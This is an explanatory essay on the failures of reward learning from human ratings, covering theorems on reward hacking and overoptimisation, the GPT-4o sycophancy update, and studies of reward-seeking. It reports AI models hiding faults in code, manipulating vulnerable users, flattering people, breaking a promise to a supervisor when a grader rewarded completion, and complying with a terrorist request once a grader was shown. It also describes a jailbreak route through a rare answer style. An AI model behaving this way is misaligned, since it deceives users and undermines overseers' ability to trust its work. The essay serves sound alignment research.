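
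| Where she is | Her reward for a day there | Value of being there, compared with home |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 |
| Airport | −1 | 16.8 |
| Beach | 20 | 18.9 |

A program that fits rewards to her comparisons with the standard formula will return the last column instead of the middle one. Marklund and colleagues prove this for an unlimited number of comparisons, each between two single steps from the same starting state, provided that the comparisons link all the states. They assume that people judge a step by its immediate reward plus the value of the state where it ends. The standard formula is based on the assumption that people judge by reward alone, so the program counts that value as part of the reward.

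Suppose an AI arranges her travel and maximises what the program learned. If it sends her to the beach whenever possible, it scores 16.8 + 18.9 every 17 days, or about 2.1 a day. If it gets her to the airport and leaves her there, it scores 16.8 a day. So it leaves her there, and she gets the lowest average reward any plan could give her.

If the chance of a flight is ε and the beach is worth M, the AI strands her whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.08 when ε = 1/15. Since the trip is worth making only if M is above 1, the AI will strand her in almost every case where she has a reason to travel.

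When people compare longer stretches of behaviour, the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues therefore also consider a learned reward r̂ that satisfies

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

Here r is her true reward, V is the value, and c and k only change the scale (c must be positive). The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how far the program conflates the two. In the holiday example, a β of 0.13 is already enough for the airport to score higher (about 1.31 a day) than travelling whenever possible (about 1.24).

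The main theorem covers much smaller values of β. For any minimum value of β above zero, if the beach is good enough and flights are rare enough, every policy that is best by the learned reward leaves her at the airport. The proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². For a β of 0.1, that means a chance of a flight below 1 in 30 and a beach worth more than 900. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the holiday example shows. Still, a very slight confusion causes this failure only when the final reward is very large and very hard to reach.

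The theorem covers only this three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure in more complicated worlds that share two of its features, though they haven't proved it. First, the states with high reward are hard to revisit, as the beach is. If the woman could stay at the beach, the AI would send her there and leave her there. Second, some states are easy to revisit and have high value but give a reward well below average, as the airport does.

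Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case from a 2018 experiment, in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ends the game. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Anyone who expected the agent to get the key next would see being on the ladder as a good sign, and the agent received learned reward for every step it spent there.

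Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist may ask a patient to put off washing their hands for one minute, then for longer, until the urge fades. Professionals would rate a successful minute highly because it is a step towards recovery. But a cured patient stops coming, so an AI rewarded for every successful minute may get the most reward by asking for just one minute in every session. The researchers acknowledge that a well-meaning company would notice and correct this, but it might then have to do the same for the next intermediate step.

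Rewarding an agent for useful steps can change which policy is best, rather than just encourage the agent to do a job the way a person would. Designers sometimes add such rewards deliberately, because an agent learns faster if it doesn't have to wait until the end for its reward. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policy is best. Their method requires the added rewards to follow a particular form, but nothing ensures that a reward model fitted to ratings will follow it.

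The woman was right that she would rather be at the airport, but "she prefers this to that" does not imply "an agent should produce as much of this as it can". A better program could model her as someone who looks ahead, and Marklund and Van Roy proposed such a model in 2024. But the program would then need an accurate account of what she expects to happen next, and her expectations may be wrong. If Alice chose vegetables because of a false belief about her health, the program must separate the influence of that belief from that of her tastes. This is again the problem of separating a person's planner from her reward, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone will solve it perfectly.

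### Good ratings for bad answers

Raters usually see an answer but not its consequences. Suppose they compare two computer programs, one correct and one with a fault that appears only in unusual cases. If they can't find the fault, they will choose each program about half the time, and the reward model will score the two equally. If the faulty program looks tidier and 60% of raters prefer it, its score will be higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. More ratings from the same people would only make that figure more precise.

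*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests whether ordinary training can lead a model to mislead people when nobody intends it to. Earlier studies had used rewards that were deliberately easy to exploit. In this experiment, people judged a model's work before and after it went through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers compared those judgements with answers already known to be right or wrong, and asked the participants how the model had misled them.

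On a programming task, the trained model learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators had devised. Its programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people usually look for, so an evaluator who checked for those errors and ran a few tests would have found little wrong. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. Programs scored better when their faults were hidden, so training made hidden faults relatively more common.

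Defining good as what *careful* raters would prefer, given more time or better tools than these evaluators had, is probably safer. But that definition is safe only for work that careful raters can judge, and developers want AI systems partly for work that people find hard to check.

Another weakness of ratings from ordinary users is that an AI can win over some users more easily than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes experiments in which researchers trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings that resemble everyday use. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly towards everyone else.

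Manipulation can raise a model's average approval even if few users are vulnerable to it. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. An honest answer gets a thumbs-up from 60% of all users, while a manipulative one gets a thumbs-up from 90% of vulnerable users but only 20% of the rest. A model that manipulated everybody would see its approval fall to about 21%. A model that can recognise the vulnerable users and manipulates only them gets 60.6%, because it gains approval from them without losing any from the rest. A developer who watches the average will see an improvement of only 0.6 percentage points and have no reason to investigate.

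Because the users were simulated, the experiments don't measure how many real people would respond this way. They do show that training can lead a model to identify a small group of users without any instruction to look for one. A model that treats people differently doesn't have to please the average user, so the experiments also count against the defence that a few bad ratings will disappear in the average.

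### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of serving them. The responses flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

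OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals and chooses how much weight each gets. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

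A small change in the weights of the reward signals can lead training to favor flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while the thumbs data score it 3 points above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs data have the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower overall. If the main signal has 70%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and every update from then on makes flattery more likely.

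These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the trouble.

OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't catch the problem. The new version generally did well on standard tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, rather than flattery of ordinary ones. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it, but the trial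 relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, so it was likely to miss the same fault.

If "good" means whatever users rate highly, the update may well have been an improvement. OpenAI judged it by other standards, including its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better definition of good, since people may tire of flattery. But as Carroll and colleagues' examples show, a model could also achieve it by changing its users enough.

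### Working for the grader

In all these cases, training rewards an undesirable kind of answer, and the model can produce it without representing the rater. A capable model might also learn to work out what will score well and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Their grader is an automated program, not a person, but its scores play the same part in training as a rater's.

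Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model whose goal is to help its user behaves the same as one whose goal is a high score, as long as the grader rewards helping. Describing a different grader in the prompt may not reveal the difference, because a capable model may disbelieve the description or recognise it as a test. The researchers, from the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as style guides and transcripts of company meetings, and trained the models on them as if they were ordinary text.

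Some documents were about trivial points of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, which doesn't affect what the program does. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards double quotation marks and that users prefer single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses double marks much more often than the second, the model is following what the grader rewards rather than what users prefer.

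Both copies have to learn that the two parties disagree, because in early trials a model taught only one party's wishes inferred that the other party wanted the same. A model that used double marks because the grader liked them might then have been trying to please its users, having inferred that they liked the marks too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3, an OpenAI model, saved at different stages of a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership more strongly than earlier versions did. When the documents described conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, the models' preferences changed much less during training. The run seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in particular, rather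 than to authority in general.

In another, less trivial test, a model promises its supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't complete its task without that tool. Half the copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and half had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
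|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks like the more honest of the two if you see only the last column. An evaluator who tested it in a setting where honesty seemed to score well would have approved of it, but it would have stopped being honest if its beliefs about the grader had changed.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks. Its average shift in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*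 (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less, which matched its makers' impression that it had not learned to cheat as strongly.

The researchers limit their claims about o3 to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding, where training is intense and it is often obvious what the grader checks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after a similar kind of training, but didn't find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it is good evidence that training on automatic scores doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

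A model may also seek reward only in some situations. The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model cheated freely on such tasks. When an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, it refused, as the normal version did. But the researchers could get it to comply by telling it that a grader would score its answer and making the grader visible.

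That behaviour is close to taking the definition literally. If good is whatever the grader prefers, then an answer the grader prefers is good no matter what else is wrong with it, and when there is no grader, the definition gives no guidance.

### Why varied training may make this worse

When a model learns the wrong lesson from its training, the standard remedy is to train it on more varied cases. For example, an agent that has always found a coin at the right-hand end of a level may have learned only to run right, and developers can correct this by moving the coin. Højmark and colleagues explain why this remedy may fail when a grader assigns the reward. A model that pursues reward by correctly predicting what the grader wants also scores highly in every new case, so varying the cases doesn't expose it.

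Training on a variety of tasks may even help reward-seeking to spread. Suppose a model has 10,000 training attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, a habit that works only for that task can earn reward 10,000 times. If they are split evenly among 1,000 kinds of task, the same habit can earn reward only ten times. A habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing it can earn reward on all 10,000 attempts in both cases, so variety reduces the reward available to narrower habits but not to this one.

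*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model, where sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

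The basic mechanism has some experimental support. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population. In the equation, part of a trait's change in each generation depends on how strongly the trait correlates with reproductive success, whether or not it causes that success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracked three features of its internal activity. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its later change, although the size and timing varied.

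This falls well short of showing that variety produces reward-seeking in large models. The experiment followed features of a small training run, and the prediction about variety assumes that reward-seeking is a single strategy that a model can carry from one task to the next. Anthropic's cheating model did carry its habits from some graded tasks to others, but not into ordinary conversation, which suggests that how far they spread depends on what the model treats as the same kind of situation.

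### Ratings as evidence

Developers could fairly object that they don't define values as whatever people rate highly. They treat ratings as imperfect evidence of what would be good for people, and they correct for its faults. OpenAI uses many reward signals because it doesn't think users' approval is enough, and it withdrew the GPT-4o update when training on approval made the model sycophantic.

Deliberate correction can also work quite well. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a study in which OpenAI's researchers added a small amount of training on realistic conversations, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, a set that included tests of sycophancy, deception and cheating for reward. Training on health conversations alone improved its behaviour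 in unrelated areas, and later attempts to train it into harmful behaviour had less effect. If a modest number of better-chosen ratings improves a model this broadly, flaws in the other ratings may matter less than one would fear. But the benchmarks are graded too, so a model that had become better at guessing what graders want would also do well on many of them.

Ratings can serve as evidence or as a definition, depending on the stage of development. In the training step, as OpenAI describes it, the model writes a response, reward signals score it, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely. Suppose again that the tidy but faulty program scores 0.41 more than the correct one. The update makes the faulty program more likely, just as it would if the 0.41 reflected real merit. A scientist who treats a reading as evidence can check whether the instrument was broken, but nothing in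 this training step checks whether the rating was wrong.

Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point. This limits the damage, because the model can't go to strange extremes to get high ratings. But the penalty depends on how much the model has changed, not on whether it has improved, so it limits good changes as well as bad ones. Combining several signals doesn't change the update step either, because the model is still trained to increase a single total.

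During training, whatever the reward signals rate highly counts as good. People can treat the ratings as evidence only before training, when they choose raters and weights, or afterwards, when they decide whether to release the result. To do so, they need another standard to compare the ratings with, and they must be willing to act on it even when the ratings look good. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the positive test results and released the update because the users who tried it had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over such concerns even when test results are good.

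## Does success in tested cases show that a procedure can be trusted in untested ones?

A program that correctly reads 99% of handwritten postcodes on envelopes it has never seen will probably do about as well next week, because much the same people will be writing the envelopes and nobody decides what to post based on how the program will read it. A reward model's test results are less reassuring, because the agent using the model chooses which cases come up and looks for those the model scores highest.

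Suppose the kitchen robot has learned to score recipes from its owner's ratings, and each night it cooks the highest-scoring of 10,000 recipes. Its scores are right for 9,999 of them, but it gives the highest score to one revolting stew, so it cooks the stew every night. A test on 100 recipes picked at random would miss the stew 99% of the time, and a test on every recipe would show 99.99% accuracy.

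This is an example of *distribution shift*, a change between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. Here the robot causes the shift by looking for the best recipe. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) say there is an *error-regret mismatch* when a learned reward function has low error on its data but leads to a policy with high regret. They ask what kind of data would rule this out.

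### Safe data distributions

A data distribution D gives the probability that each case (a situation paired with an action) appears in the training data. Fluri and colleagues measure the error of a learned reward function as its average distance from the true reward R over cases drawn from D, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards. They rescale regret so that it is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst.

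D is *safe* for a permitted error ε and a permitted regret L if, whenever a learned reward function has error at most ε, any policy that is best according to that function has regret below L by the true reward.

The first theorem is encouraging because it shows that D is safe for some ε above zero if D gives every case positive probability. As the average error shrinks, the error on each case must shrink too, until the learned function is too close to R to favour a bad policy.

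The question is how small ε has to be. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a sufficient condition:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range J_R / range R) · min D · L

Here min D is the probability of the rarest case. Range R is the difference between the highest and lowest reward for a single step, and range J_R is the difference between the total rewards of the best and worst policies. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count towards those totals.

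Leaving aside the √2, the part of the formula that involves γ and the two ranges is at most 1, because no policy can do better than collect the highest reward at every step. Suppose it equals 1, the most favourable value. If the rarest case has a probability of one in a million and we permit a regret of 0.1, the error must be below 0.707 × 0.000001 × 0.1, or about 7 in 100 million.

The requirement is so strict because a small average error can hide a large error on a rare case. If the average error is ε, the error on a case with probability p can be as large as ε/p. An average error of 7 in 100 million therefore still allows an error of 0.07 on the rarest case. An average error of one in a million allows an error of 1, enough to score the worst possible case as highly as the best. A better proof could not relax the requirement much, since Fluri and colleagues show that their bound is within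 a factor of √2 of the best possible.

One in a million is also far too high a probability for a language model's rarest answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10^100 possible twenty-word answers, so the rarest can't have a probability above 1 in 10^100. Most of these answers are gibberish, but the theorem requires the reward model to score them accordingly.

### Rare answer styles

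In practice, developers can't choose ε to suit the rarest case. They train until the error is about as low as they can get it and then use the model. Fluri and colleagues therefore also fix ε in advance and ask which data distributions are safe. They prove that a distribution D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the cases it reaches have a total probability below ε under D.

A reward function can match the true reward everywhere except in the cases that the bad policy reaches, where it gives slightly more than the highest true reward. Those cases are so rare in the data that the average error stays within ε. The bad policy is the best one according to this function.

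Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can come in many styles, including different languages, and some styles will hardly ever appear in the training data, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could penalise bomb instructions in ordinary English but reward them in this style, with almost no effect on its training error. A chatbot trained to get high scores might then learn to use the style.

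Adding harmful answers with cat emojis to the data would not solve the problem, because no data distribution is safe if there are enough styles. Suppose the permitted error is 0.01 and there are 100 bad policies, each with its own style, so that no two ever produce the same case. The probabilities that D gives to the 100 styles add up to at most 1, so at least one style has a probability of 0.01 or less. Take a learned function that matches the true reward everywhere except in that style, where it gives the highest possible reward. Its average error is at most 0.01, so it passes the test, but no policy scores higher on it than the bad policy that uses that style. Adding more examples of that style reduces the share of other cases, and some style will always have a probability of 0.01 or less.

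The problem remains when developers add the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback with such a penalty, where raters typically compare answers that the starting model wrote. The resulting data are unsafe if, for every prompt, there is a bad answer that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to write. A well-behaved starting model seldom writes terrible answers, so raters seldom get to mark them down.

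This is a worst-case analysis, so a distribution counts as unsafe if even one low-error reward function would lead to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce that function. A neural network that has learned to penalise bomb instructions in English, French and Japanese may well also penalise them when they include cat emojis. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and describe their results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. They suggest that error-regret mismatch may help to explain jailbreaks, the tricks that get chatbots to break their rules, but leave open how much it contributes in practice.

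Developers also can't easily check whether their own data are safe. For the case without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues found a list of linear inequalities that D satisfies if and only if it is safe. But writing out the inequalities requires knowing the true reward, which is what the developers were trying to learn. A better learning method wouldn't solve the problem of poor coverage either, at least in the worst case. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, for every learner, there is some true reward for which poor coverage leads to high regret.

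### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, approach the problem through rankings instead of average errors. They consider a true reward function and a *proxy*, the function that the agent actually maximises. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

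where J is a policy's expected total reward. An agent that switched from π to π′ would then improve its score while making things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It earns a reward for each room it cleans.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
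| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone |

The third and fourth proxies are the same, so whether a proxy is hackable can depend on a small difference in how much someone cares about the kitchen. Nobody can see that difference by inspecting the proxy.

The two safe pairs are safe only if the robot never acts at random. In the first row, for example, suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The first robot scores higher on the proxy (0.5 against 0), but the second scores higher on the true reward (1 against 0.5).

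Skalse and colleagues prove that, if random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same score. The reason is easiest to see when the two functions agree about the best and worst policies. Each function can then be rescaled so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. If some other policy gets 0.8 from the proxy but only 0.6 from the true reward, an agent could instead follow the best policy with probability 0.7 and the worst one otherwise. This mixture gets 0.7 from both functions, so the proxy ranks it below the other policy and the true reward ranks it above.

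Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because the same argument works within that set. If the list of policies is finite, though, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't a copy of the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues admit that this is a very demanding standard. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if it ranks clean plates above solving climate change, even though no robot will discover how to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before relying on it.

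### Over-optimised reward models

Experiments are needed to find out how often optimisation goes wrong. The standard early one is in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

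One way to optimise is *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, d = α/β, losing the whole gain. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. A penalty on the divergence had much the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warned that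 this result might depend on their settings.

The gold score falls, instead of levelling off, only if errors get worse among the answers that optimisation favours, like the robot's error about the stew. Random errors needn't cause a fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width, half of every apparent gain is real and the gold score keeps rising. A constant error does no harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

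Developers now often grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and this newer method can fail in the same way. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy and gold scores at first rose together. The gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

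More data helps, but remarkably slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simple model the improvement in true reward can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ measures how much the true rewards of different answers vary, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data say nothing about the other answers, so the agent can't expect to do better than the best of those 2pM. If true rewards follow a bell curve, the best of N answers is typically about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

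Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M accounted for 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. Doubling √log M from its value at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

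These results suggest that developers should stop optimising at a point that depends on how much data they have. Choosing the reward model with the highest test accuracy can also lead to worse results. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the models trained with the quick judges reached a higher gold score in seven of eight comparisons.

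The reasoning judges had also been trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. But the researchers found a similar result when they compared versions of a single reasoning judge saved at several stages. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a likely reason for results of this kind. During training, a reward model scores only answers from the model being trained, which may be quite unlike the answers in a benchmark. Test accuracy is still useful when the two sets of answers are similar. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), scores on that benchmark strongly predict how well a reward model does at best-of-n, where it only has to choose among answers from an existing model. How well it works in reinforcement learning also depends on whether the reward model and the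 model being trained come from the same lineage.

### Searching a whole vocabulary

Reward models can score any text, so researchers can also search for the answers a model scores highest and lowest. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading open reward models to score every *token* in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words, fragments and symbols from which a language model builds text, and each of these models had about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

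The highest-scoring answers were mostly sensible, although they differed between models. "LOVE" scored highest in one model, and "freedom" scored highest in another from the same developer. The lowest-scoring answers were stranger. In the first model they were violent crimes and slurs, and in the second they were mostly scraps of computer code. But "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the second model's entire vocabulary, just below "jihadists".

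Presumably no rater ever judged "homosexuals" a worse answer to this question than "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject, and that the model therefore learns to give the words themselves lower scores. A test on ordinary conversations could easily miss this, since few people answer the question with either word.

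The search also turned up milder oddities. Most of the models favoured common words over rare ones. On the prompt about the *worst* thing ever, eight of the ten still showed this preference after adjustment for how positive or negative each word was. A few answers, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well as both the best and the worst thing ever.

An exhaustive search is possible only because the answers are so short. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 16 billion two-token answers, so for longer texts researchers have to sample or search selectively. The benchmark *reWordBench* (2025) alters a reward model's inputs in ways that shouldn't change which answer is better. Even small changes greatly reduced the accuracy of leading reward models, and some did significantly worse than guessing. Training the models to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust, including to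 other kinds of alteration.

When the training data don't settle how a reward model treats an unusual answer, the result depends partly on the language model it was built from, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). Reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The researchers then trained reward models built on both in the same way, with the same comparisons. The difference shrank as they added data, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. In a further test with models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, 100,000 weren't enough.

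So two reward models can learn from identical ratings and still disagree about cases that the ratings don't cover. Their disagreement follows a pattern that nobody chose, which makes the problem worse than the theorems alone suggest. But these models are far from the worst case. Most of what they learned from ordinary text about which words are pleasant and which are horrible is correct, and it carries over to answers that no rater has seen.

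### Checking the cases that optimisation will reach

If ordinary cases are a poor test, developers can collect ratings for the cases an optimised agent is likely to produce. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies how to do this when expert labels are expensive. It assumes that developers have a cheap automatic judge, use a limited number of expert labels to correct it, and then optimise against the corrected judge.

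Their bound on regret is the product of how hard the developers optimise, how large the judge's remaining errors are on the labelled sample, and a *coverage factor*. The coverage factor is large if an optimised model might often produce some output that the sample hardly ever contains. Unlike Fluri and colleagues' bound, this one doesn't depend on the rarest of all possible cases, because rare outputs don't make it large if optimisation won't make them common.

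They also describe a simple example in which optimisation makes rare bad answers common. A model gives a good answer 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives one of 1,000 bad answers, each equally likely. (The figures are ours.) The judge mistakenly scores every bad answer 1 point above the good one. Optimisation multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 10, each bad answer becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to the good one, so the bad answers' combined share of the output rises from 0.1% to 96%.

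Suppose each expert label corrects the judge only for the answer the expert read. If the experts label a random sample of the original model's output, they will almost always be reading the good answer. After 1.8 million labels, they would probably still not have seen about 165 of the bad answers, and after optimisation those 165 would make up nearly four-fifths of the final model's output.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose *envelope sampling* instead. They consider every reward function reasonably close to the judge's, and the model that optimising each one would produce. They then choose outputs to label in proportion to the highest probability that any of these models would give them. In the example, about 20,000 labels chosen this way would be enough to find all the bad answers, with 95% confidence. The method also reduced reward hacking in two experiments with real language models,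 one on writing clinical notes and one on sycophancy, whereas labelling the original model's output did not.

The guarantee depends on the true reward being reasonably close to the judge's, which the researchers concede usually can't be verified. If the judge is badly wrong about something that neither it nor any nearby reward function would favour, the experts may never see it.

### If the procedure is the definition

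Each of these theorems compares a learned reward with a true reward R, and the experiments use a gold model or expert labels in place of R. If we define human values as the output of the procedure P, the learned reward is the true reward, so its error is zero in every case, tested or not. Any policy that is best by the learned reward then has no regret, and the proxy can't be hacked.

If human values are defined as whatever a procedure P outputs, P can't be wrong, even when it rates a chatbot's answer explaining bomb-making with cat emojis as excellent. That would hold even if P gave out scores at random, so it isn't evidence that P is any good. Someone who adopts a procedure as a definition can't also cite its low error as a reason to trust it.

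The remaining option is Armstrong's test of looking for results that people reject. The cases have to be new, because P has already been fitted to the old ones. Christian and colleagues' vocabulary search can serve as such a test. People can object to a definition of value that ranks "homosexuals" as almost the worst of 128,000 answers, even if they have no theory of true reward.

If R stood for what people would say about each case on seeing it, much of the theorems' mathematics would apply again, including the discouraging results. People may accept a definition in a thousand cases and reject it in the next, and the chance of finding that case depends on whether somebody tests the kinds of cases a capable agent will encounter. That is a good reason to borrow a method like envelope sampling even if one doesn't believe in R.

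But R has a definite value in every case in these theorems, whereas the survey about communist reporters suggests that people may have no definite judgement in some cases. Unless the agent acts cautiously in unfamiliar cases, it will rely on P where people are least able to say whether P is acceptable.

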